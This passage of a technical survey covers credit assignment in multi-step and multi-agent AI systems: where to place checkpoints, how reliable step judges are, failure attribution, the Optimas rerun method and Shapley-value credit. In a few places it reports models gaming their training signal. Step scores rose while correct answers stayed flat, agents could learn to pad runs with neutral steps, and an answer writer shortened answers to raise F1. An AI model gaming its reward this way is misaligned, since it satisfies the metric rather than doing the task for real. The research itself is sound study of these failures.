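
### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint in the middle of the process is much more effective because the signal passes through fewer stages before it is measured. In the semiconductor example, with η = 0.85 and a combined error rate of 10 percent, Emadi's bound for the first stage is about 13,700 wafers without a checkpoint and about 240 with one at stage 25. A final test costs $10 per wafer and an intermediate inspection costs $50, so the checkpoint raises the cost of testing each wafer from $10 to $60 but lowers the minimum total cost from about $137,000 to about $14,000.

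If every step blurs the signal equally, even spacing is best, because the longest stretch without a checkpoint determines how hard the hardest step is to assess. If some steps blur it more, checkpoints should be closer together around those steps. Emadi's method adds up ln(1/η) step by step from the beginning and places a checkpoint at the last point before the total exceeds what the available runs can support. In an example with 1,000 customers, each contacted 50 times, the early contacts are much less predictable than the later ones, and the method places its only checkpoint after the 16th contact.

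Developers who have a label for every step still have to decide how to combine the labels. Adding them up can be misleading when every step has to be right. If a system gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it averages 99 correct steps in a 100-step run, but only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of its runs contain no error. Emadi examined 50 of a language model's solutions to grade-school math problems and found that 16 percent reached the wrong answer even though at least four fifths of their steps were right.

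Training directly on the chance that all steps are right can give a weak signal when there are many steps. At 95 percent accuracy per step, the signal over 100 steps is only about 0.6 percent as strong as the signal from summing the labels. Emadi therefore suggests starting with the sum and shifting toward the chance of an error-free run as the system improves.

### Why the two theories disagree

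Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage. Jia and colleagues need C to stay moderate, but it can grow exponentially when any step may fail. Suppose the old policy gets each of 50 steps right 90 percent of the time, and the situation includes whether an error has occurred so far. About 0.5 percent of the old runs reach the end without an error, so C is about 190 for a policy that never makes an error. For 100 steps, C is about 38,000.

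The problem is worse in a language model's reasoning, where the situation is usually all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the final situation then means covering the whole run, so their improvement over earlier bounds disappears. A retriever and a writer are only two steps, but an agent with a long transcript may well have the same problem.

The theorems also use different measures of success. In the example with sound and flawed outputs, an error 50 steps from the end lowers the chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Emadi counts missing that error as a failure, whereas Jia and colleagues measure only the policy's value, which hardly changes. But the error could start to matter if developers make the later steps more reliable. If each step has only a 0.1 percent chance of changing a sound output into a flawed one or back, sound runs end well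 95 percent of the time and flawed ones 5 percent. The error then matters a great deal, though it is also easy to detect.

Emadi's bound also assumes that the learner assesses an early step from the final results alone. A learner who can recognize the situations in between could use final results to learn which late situations are good, and then which earlier situations lead to them. Jia and colleagues' analysis relies on this kind of structure. It is still uncertain how serious the decay is in practice, because Emadi confirmed its rate on artificial chains with known values of η and left estimating η from data to future work.

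Learning from final results can be difficult even in a short chain. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to discover good actions by trying them. It proves that final results are enough, with a polynomial number of runs, if a single mix of data could cover every policy the agent might try. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed to learn from final results grows exponentially with the number of features behind the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

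The value of intermediate labels also depends on the form of the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) compares numerical totals with yes-or-no verdicts, given at the end of each segment of a run. Dividing the run into more segments hardly speeds up learning from totals. With yes-or-no verdicts, the bounds on the agent's losses depend on exp(H·r/(2m)), where H is the number of steps, r is the largest reward for a step and m is the number of segments. For 50 steps with rewards of up to 0.2, this term is about 148 with one verdict on the whole run and 2.7 with a verdict on each of five segments. Pairwise judgments also have two possible answers, so intermediate labels may help more with learning from them than the results for numerical totals suggest.

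### Whether judges can label a step reliably

All of this assumes the labels are right, but a judge may have to assess a step without knowing what comes next. Emadi gives the examples of a proof step that looks irregular but is valid in context, and a part that nobody can test until the product is assembled.

In *ToolComp*, people labeled each step before the model took the next one, and rewrote the step if it was wrong. This keeps an early mistake from spoiling later steps, but the labelers had to judge whether a step was a reasonable move toward the answer, not whether it would help.

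Nath and colleagues also asked language models whether the original wrong step or the human correction was better. OpenAI's o1-preview chose the correction 80 percent of the time, while most other models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose it 58 to 73 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) found that larger and stronger models judge tool calls better but still need specialized training. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models against human labels and found that they may favor positive labels and struggle to recognize neutral steps. This is a problem for assigning credit, since an agent rewarded for neutral steps could learn to add more of them. The models' step scores still helped, alongside final results, to choose the best of several attempts.

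Step scores become less reliable when a model trains directly on them. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores rose during such training while the number of correct answers stayed flat. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on an easier set of math problems but much less well on a harder set, where many correct solutions received low scores. Step labels would be most useful on hard problems, where final results are least informative.

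The method reduces the damage by comparing each step only with other steps from attempts at the same problem, so raising all the scores together gains nothing. It also credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow, because how good a step looks may not show whether it leads to the solution.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Developers often have a log of a failed run and want to know which component to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best automated method identified the agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the step in only 14.2 percent, and that some methods did worse than random guessing. An agent may act many times in a run, so a method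 can name the right agent but the wrong step.

Part of the difficulty was missing information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. They estimate that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21 percent of the cases. They collected 220 failed runs with complete logs and tested a language-model agent that could search them and knew the correct final answer:

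| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log and reruns of the system | 67% | 33% |

Without the correct answer, accuracy with the complete log fell to 59 percent for finding the component and 26 percent for finding the step. Accuracy also depends on how the log is organized. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy in finding the exact step rose from 46.4 percent with raw logs to 55.2 percent when the model could explore a graph of how steps influenced one another.

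Researchers disagree about what the right step is. Suppose the retriever returns a retracted study, a checker meant to catch such problems lets it through, and the writer relies on it.

- *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest error that ultimately causes the failure, which would be the retriever's.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. They would blame the checker, because the report could still have been saved until then.
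- *DCFA* (2026) looks for the step whose correction would recover the right outcome. Correcting either the retriever or the checker would do so, which leaves a tie.

More logs wouldn't settle this, because the definitions disagree even when everyone knows exactly what happened.

Experts also disagree when they work from the same instructions. On their first attempt, the experts labeling the 220 runs had an agreement score of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to label every step of 289 logs. The experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one illustration, an analyst blames an early step because they expect the system to start by searching the web, while another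 considers it acceptable to start by writing code.

They argue that benchmarks with a single correct answer therefore make language models look worse than they are. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a developer decide which component to train. Blaming a component requires a claim about what would have happened if it had acted differently, and a log only records what happened in one run.

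### Correct steps and useful steps

A label can describe whether a step meets some standard of its own, such as correctness, or how much it raises the expected final result, which is its value. The labelers in *ToolComp* judged something close to correctness, while the probability of reaching a right answer measures value. Correctness and value can differ, since a true statement may contribute nothing to a proof, and a mistake may do no harm if a later component reliably fixes it.

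A librarian's rating of a list of sources remains valid when the writer improves, but developers would have to collect labels of local value again.

But ratings of correctness don't measure how much readers care about it. Suppose the librarian marks lists of sources as good or poor. If readers prefer the report based on the good list 73 percent of the time when question and style are the same, a good mark is worth 1 in system-level utility in that style. If they prefer it only half the time, the librarian's standard doesn't matter to them. So developers still need comparisons of final outputs to turn these ratings into part-worths.

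Labels of value are already on the readers' scale, but even perfect labels can't determine how to divide the payoff between components, because potential shaping can change the division without changing the difference in local value between two sets of sources.

It therefore matters what developers ask the judges. A judge can decide whether a list of sources is accurate and relevant by reading it. To decide whether the list will lead to a good report, the judge would have to predict how the writer will use it. Running the writer and comparing the reports is more direct.

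## Replacing one component's output and rerunning the rest: Optimas

Developers who skip the reruns and rely on the system's logs can draw the wrong conclusion, even though the logs contain thousands of source lists and the reports that followed them. Suppose a system has answered 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones, and the retriever sometimes returns an unusually long list of sources, mostly when the question is hard.

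| | Good reports from long lists | Good reports from standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Hard questions | 160 of 400 | 30 of 100 |
| All questions | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Long lists raise the chance of a good report by 10 points on both easy and hard questions, but they look worse by 20 points because difficulty is a *confounder*, which causes both long lists and poor reports. If the developers give the writer both kinds of list for every question, 65 percent of the reports from long lists are good, against 55 percent from standard ones. This is an intervention, in which they replace one component's output, keep what came before it fixed, and run the rest of the system.

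Comparing two reports on the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but other common causes can remain. In one run, the planner might misread the question, causing the retriever to find irrelevant sources and also giving the writer a bad outline. Readers will prefer the other report, and in the log the sources will appear responsible for problems that came from the outline. Holding the plan fixed while changing the sources avoids this.

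Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with the same problem in the reasoning that language models write before answering. Hard questions need longer reasoning and also produce more wrong answers, so they generated 16 attempts at each question and compared only attempts at the same question. Attempts with a smaller share of steps on abandoned ideas were more often correct.

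Feng and colleagues tested whether abandoned ideas cause errors by taking 240 incorrect attempts, cutting each one off after an abandoned idea, and having the model continue with that idea either left in or deleted. Deleting the last abandoned idea raised the success rate from 9.7 to 23.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 and from 16.5 to 27.3 percent for GPT-oss 120B. They also cite as causal evidence the fact that picking the attempt with the smallest share of abandoned steps improves accuracy. This is less convincing, because picking attempts by any good predictor of correctness would improve accuracy, even if abandoned steps did not cause the errors.

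### How Optimas learns a local reward

Shirley Wu, Parth Sarthi, Shiyu Zhao and colleagues built *Optimas* (2025) on interventions of this kind. Where SysDPO trains all components on one shared loss, their method gives each component its own objective. To produce one training example for a component, they

1. run the system up to that component and record what has happened so far,
2. sample two candidate outputs, for instance by making the component's choices more random,
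3. run the later components from each candidate, several times if chance plays a part, and average the final scores,
4. label the candidate with the higher average as the better one.

A language model then learns a *local reward* r(x, y), which scores output y given the component's input x. It learns from the labeled pairs with the same logistic loss that developers use to fit reward models to human preferences. The aim is *local-global alignment*. For every input and any two outputs y and y′,

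if r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y′), then E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′],

where R is the score of the final output and E averages over what the later components may do. E[R | y] is the output's local value, measured in R.

The theorem assumes that a label favors y over y′ with probability σ(α·(E[R | y] − E[R | y′])), where σ is the logistic function and α measures how reliable the labels are. With unlimited pairs, the best-fitting local reward is α·E[R | y] plus a constant that depends only on the input and cancels when two outputs are compared. An output that maximizes the local reward therefore also maximizes the expected final score, as long as the other components stay the same. In practice, labels are noisy because each candidate gets only a few reruns, and that noise need not follow the logistic curve. This could distort the sizes of the local rewards, but alignment requires only that they rank the candidates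 correctly.

The component's input also has to contain enough information to determine which output is better. Suppose one user asks about snakes and another asks about programming, but the retriever receives only the search term "python" in both cases. No score that depends only on the search term and the source can rank the sources correctly for both users.

In each round of training, *Optimas* picks a component at random and improves it against its local reward. Depending on the component, it searches over prompts, trains a model's weights with reinforcement learning, or chooses among settings such as the number of passages to retrieve. It keeps the change only if the whole system's score rises on a small validation set. It then collects a few new pairs and updates the local rewards.

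### Five systems with automatic scores

Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems. All scores in the table are percentages. Mean reciprocal rank measures how close to the top the right item appears, and F1 measures word overlap with a reference answer.

| Task | Measure | Unoptimized system | Best other optimizer | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a product | Accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
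| Medical questions | Accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | Mean reciprocal rank | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions that need several documents | F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | Pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Optimas reports an average relative gain of 11.92 percent over the best baseline. This is slightly high because the comparisons for product recommendation and code don't use the highest competing score. Using the highest competing score for every task, the average gain is about 10.6 percent. The test sets for those two tasks were also small, at 99 users and 70 programming problems, so each lead amounts to about two test cases. The gains in biomedical search and multi-document questions are much more substantial.

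The local rewards were fairly accurate. When comparing two outputs of a component, they ranked the one with the higher expected final score first 77.96 percent of the time, ranging from 65 percent in the medical system to 91 percent in the coding system. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 49.52 percent of the time when given 20 examples, which is about chance. A current model might well do better, but it would still have to predict how later components will use an output from reading that output alone.

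The local reward matched the final score less consistently across different numbers of retrieved passages for the multi-document questions. The local reward was highest at 5 passages and the final score at 10, though each was almost the same at both settings. The local reward was much lower with one passage than with three, but the final score was slightly higher with one.

### When people have to judge the reruns

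In all five systems, a program calculated the final score by comparing the output with a known answer or running tests. The local rewards therefore favored whatever the metric scored highly. In the multi-document system, the component that wrote the answer learned to keep it short because extra words lower F1, even though readers might have wanted an explanation.

If readers supply the final score, they have to compare the reports that the reruns produce. Suppose one candidate always leads to a report that is better by 1 unit of utility. A single comparison mislabels the pair 27 percent of the time, and it takes a majority vote over 11 comparisons to reduce the error rate to about 5 percent. *Optimas* started with 60 pairs for each of the product system's three components. At 11 comparisons per pair, that would take about 2,000 human judgments before the first update.

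More votes don't always help, because the candidate with the higher local value can still lose most comparisons. In the earlier example, the better sources won only 45 percent of the time.

The practical solution is to fit a reward model to ordinary comparisons of finished reports and average its scores over the reruns. Readers then don't have to see any reruns, but the reward model has to score them accurately, including the strange reports that strange sources produce. If it overrates long reports, every component's local reward will favor outputs that make reports longer.

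### Local value depends on the rest of the system

Even perfect labels identify only an output's local value in the present system. In the earlier example with careless and careful writing, if the writer is careful a fraction c of the time, source set A has a local value of 3 + c and source set B has one of 6c.

| Share of careful writing | Local value of A | Local value of B | Preferred sources |
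|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 0.0 | A |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| 70% | 3.7 | 4.2 | B |
| 100% | 4.0 | 6.0 | B |

The preference reverses when the writer is careful 60 percent of the time. Unlimited reruns with a writer that is careful half the time would measure A's lead of 0.5 exactly. But that lead isn't a fixed part-worth, and it is little help in deciding what to deliver to a better writer.

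This is why *Optimas* keeps updating its rewards. Suppose the retriever learns to deliver A to a careless writer, and the writer then becomes careful. With the old local reward, the retriever keeps delivering A and the reports stay at 4. New reruns show that B is now better, so the updated reward leads the retriever to deliver B, and the reports improve to 6. Later components' rewards need updating too, because a change in the retriever can give the writer inputs unlike any that the writer's local reward was trained on.

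Updating doesn't always lead to the best system. In the earlier table of interacting utilities, source set A with technical prose was worth 0.5 and B with plain prose was worth 1, but the other two combinations were worse than both. A system that starts with A and technical prose will stay there, because changing either component alone would lower its local reward and fail the validation check. Wu and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, their method converges to a point where no change to a single component helps, but they acknowledge that this need not be the best combination.

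Developers can change several components together or start from several different systems, but they can't try every combination. Five components with four settings each have 1,024 combinations, only 15 of which differ from the current system in exactly one component.

### Preference data with one agent deviating at a time

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning study the similar question of which combinations of behavior a fixed dataset must include. Their goal is usually to find a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior.

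Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that preferences between runs at equilibrium are not enough to find an equilibrium. Their counterexample uses two games in which one player chooses up or down and wants a high payoff, while the other chooses left or right and wants a low one.

| Choices | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
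| Up, left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Down, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up, right | 1 | 0 |
| Down, left | 0 | 1 |

The equilibrium is up and left in game 1, and down and right in game 2. If the data contain only those two combinations, preferences split evenly in both games, so nobody can tell the games apart. Adding runs in which one player deviates from the equilibrium makes this possible. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under a linear model of payoffs and transitions, covering all such one-agent deviations is enough to find an approximate equilibrium.

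Unlike readers' judgments, these data include a separate preference label for each agent. A retriever and a writer share a utility, so an equilibrium for them is the same kind of stopping point that *Optimas* reaches. A with technical prose and B with plain prose are both equilibria. If only one agent deviates from A with technical prose, the result is one of the two worse combinations, so data on such deviations would show that the system is at an equilibrium but not that a better one exists.

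Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments, with preferences simulated from the true scores. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare food together, they trained agents on different mixes of recorded play:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experts only | 3 |
| Three parts experts, one part random play | 35 |
| Two parts experts, one part an expert with a weaker partner, one part random play | 222 |
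| Equal parts of these three and of weaker pairs | 239 |

Replacing some of the expert play with one-agent deviations made a very large difference here but almost none in two other games. In one of those two, though, training on expert play alone did much worse than training on any mix. So the theorem describes a worst case, and some tasks can be learned from less varied data.

The ambiguity of potential shaping also affected the experiments. Preferences between whole runs don't determine when in a run the reward arrives, and the learned rewards tended to concentrate at a few steps. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for sudden changes in reward between steps. This makes the rewards easier to train on, but their smoothness comes from the penalty rather than the preferences.

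Better coverage also protects against bad labels. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error that results when an attacker alters a fraction ε of the data. The bound grows roughly in proportion to ε if the data cover every direction in which behavior can vary, but to √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent. With 1 percent of the data altered, these terms are about 0.01 and 0.1, before multiplying by other factors.

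### Dividing credit with Shapley values

When two components cause a result together, changing one at a time can count the same effect twice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose both did, and each would go wrong again 30 percent of the time if repeated. Repeating either step alone lowers the chance of failure from 100 to 30 percent, an effect of 70 percentage points. The two effects add up to 140 points, but repeating both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 91 points, to 9 percent.

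The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages a step's effect over every order in which the steps could be added. Let v be the chance of failure when certain steps stay as they were and the system repeats the others. For two steps, the value of step 1 is

½·[v(1) − v(none)] + ½·[v(1 and 2) − v(2)] = ½·(0.3 − 0.09) + ½·(1 − 0.3) = 0.455.

Step 2 gets the same, and together they account for exactly 0.91. Shah tested a method that samples random orders. On an artificial case with this total, it estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third one.

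*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a system's score among language-model agents by Shapley value, partly because the shares add up to the whole score and a harmful agent gets a negative share. But a fair division of credit isn't necessarily a good training objective. In the example with careless and careful writing, the baseline is B with careless writing, which scores 0. Switching to A adds 3 if the writing is careless and subtracts 2 if it is careful, so the switch has a Shapley value of ½·3 + ½·(−2) = 0.5. A retriever trained to maximize this value would give A even to a careful writer, for whom B is better.

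Exact Shapley values also require a result for every combination of components, which means 1,024 results for ten components. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) therefore approximates an agent's share by the final score minus the score with that agent removed. This resembles the credit that Li and colleagues gave their Thinker.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that removing a message measures something other than that message's value. Suppose the writer produces a good report 70 percent of the time from one list of sources, 60 percent from another and 20 percent from no list. Removal gives the lists scores of 50 and 40 points. The 10-point difference is correct, so removal still ranks the better list higher. But most of each score reflects how badly the writer does with an empty message, so the scores are a poor basis for comparing the retriever with other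 components. More reruns don't reduce this distortion.

### How many reruns it takes

Chen and colleagues instead compare each message with other messages that the same agent could have sent. If n alternatives share B reruns equally, the variance of an alternative's estimated advantage over the others is

σ²·n² / (B·(n − 1)),

where σ² is the variance of the final score after a given message. With eight reruns, two alternatives and a success rate near 50 percent, the standard error is 35 percentage points, so only very large effects would show up.

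Longer chains make this harder because an early message often has little influence on the result. With four alternative opening messages and four reruns of each, the rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain, 0.15 with five agents and 0.01 with ten. The noise grew somewhat, but the correlation fell mainly because the alternatives differed much less in value.

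A learned local reward like the one in *Optimas* saves reruns by predicting their results, but the predictions can be less accurate. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the value of each message, its rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with a reference based on 16 reruns per message. Rankings from four new reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. *Optimas* uses a different model, so its gap in accuracy may be smaller.

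Reruns can still be practical in training, since only the later messages have to be generated again. In a two-agent system, two opening messages with four continuations each take 10 messages, while eight complete runs take 16. With eight runs per problem, a system trained on these comparisons scored 82.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 percent for a method that gave every message in a run the same credit.

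*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the computation needed to assess every message rises quickly in long runs. Replacing each message once and rerunning the rest of the run each time takes 55 new messages for a run of 10 and 5,050 for a run of 100.

Even large experiments may leave individual effects unclear. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) used 27,520 continuations to study 172 decisions by an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Effect sizes correlated fairly well between two independent sets of reruns, at 0.74, but the rankings of the decisions correlated at only 0.33. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

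Chance can also make a step appear to have caused a failure when it didn't. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. If later steps involve chance and the unchanged step would lead to success in 10 percent of reruns, ten replacements that are only as good as the original will produce at least one success 65 percent of the time. Zhang avoids this error by rerunning the original action as well. On 30 failed runs, the best replacement at a step chosen by its score raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over rerunning the original action. Its advantage over the best replacement at a randomly chosen step was 3.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, so the steps chosen by score may not have been the ones that most needed replacing.

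### When a component cannot be replaced or rerun

A rerun measures local value correctly only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the log records everything that affects the later steps, including tool results and stored memories, developers can restore the situation exactly. If something was random, they can resample it, which adds noise but no bias. If something relevant was not logged and cannot be resampled, such as the state of an outside website at the time, the rerun may give the wrong answer.

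Some actions, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, can't safely be repeated to try several alternatives on the same customer. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and demonstrates the method on simulated ones. A simulation can work, but the local value is then measured in the simulation rather than in real use.

Reusing the later steps of an old log can't substitute for rerunning them. *The Replay Gap* (2026) studied what happens when developers replace the model behind an agent partway through a task. After an early replacement, the agent's next action differed in about three quarters of the runs. Using the old log to judge the new model would therefore mean assessing 92 to 97 percent of its later decisions in situations that never arose.

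If developers can't intervene, they can sometimes use the randomness that a component already has. Suppose a retriever picks at random between two source lists when given exactly the same input. Earlier steps in the run can affect that pick only through the input, so comparing the resulting reports identifies the difference in the lists' local value for that input, averaged over the situations in which the input occurs. The log has to contain the full input, and the same input has to come up often enough with each list. If the retriever always returns the same list for a given input, the developers have to wait for an outside change that affects only the retriever, like the overnight database update, or ask people to judge the sources directly.
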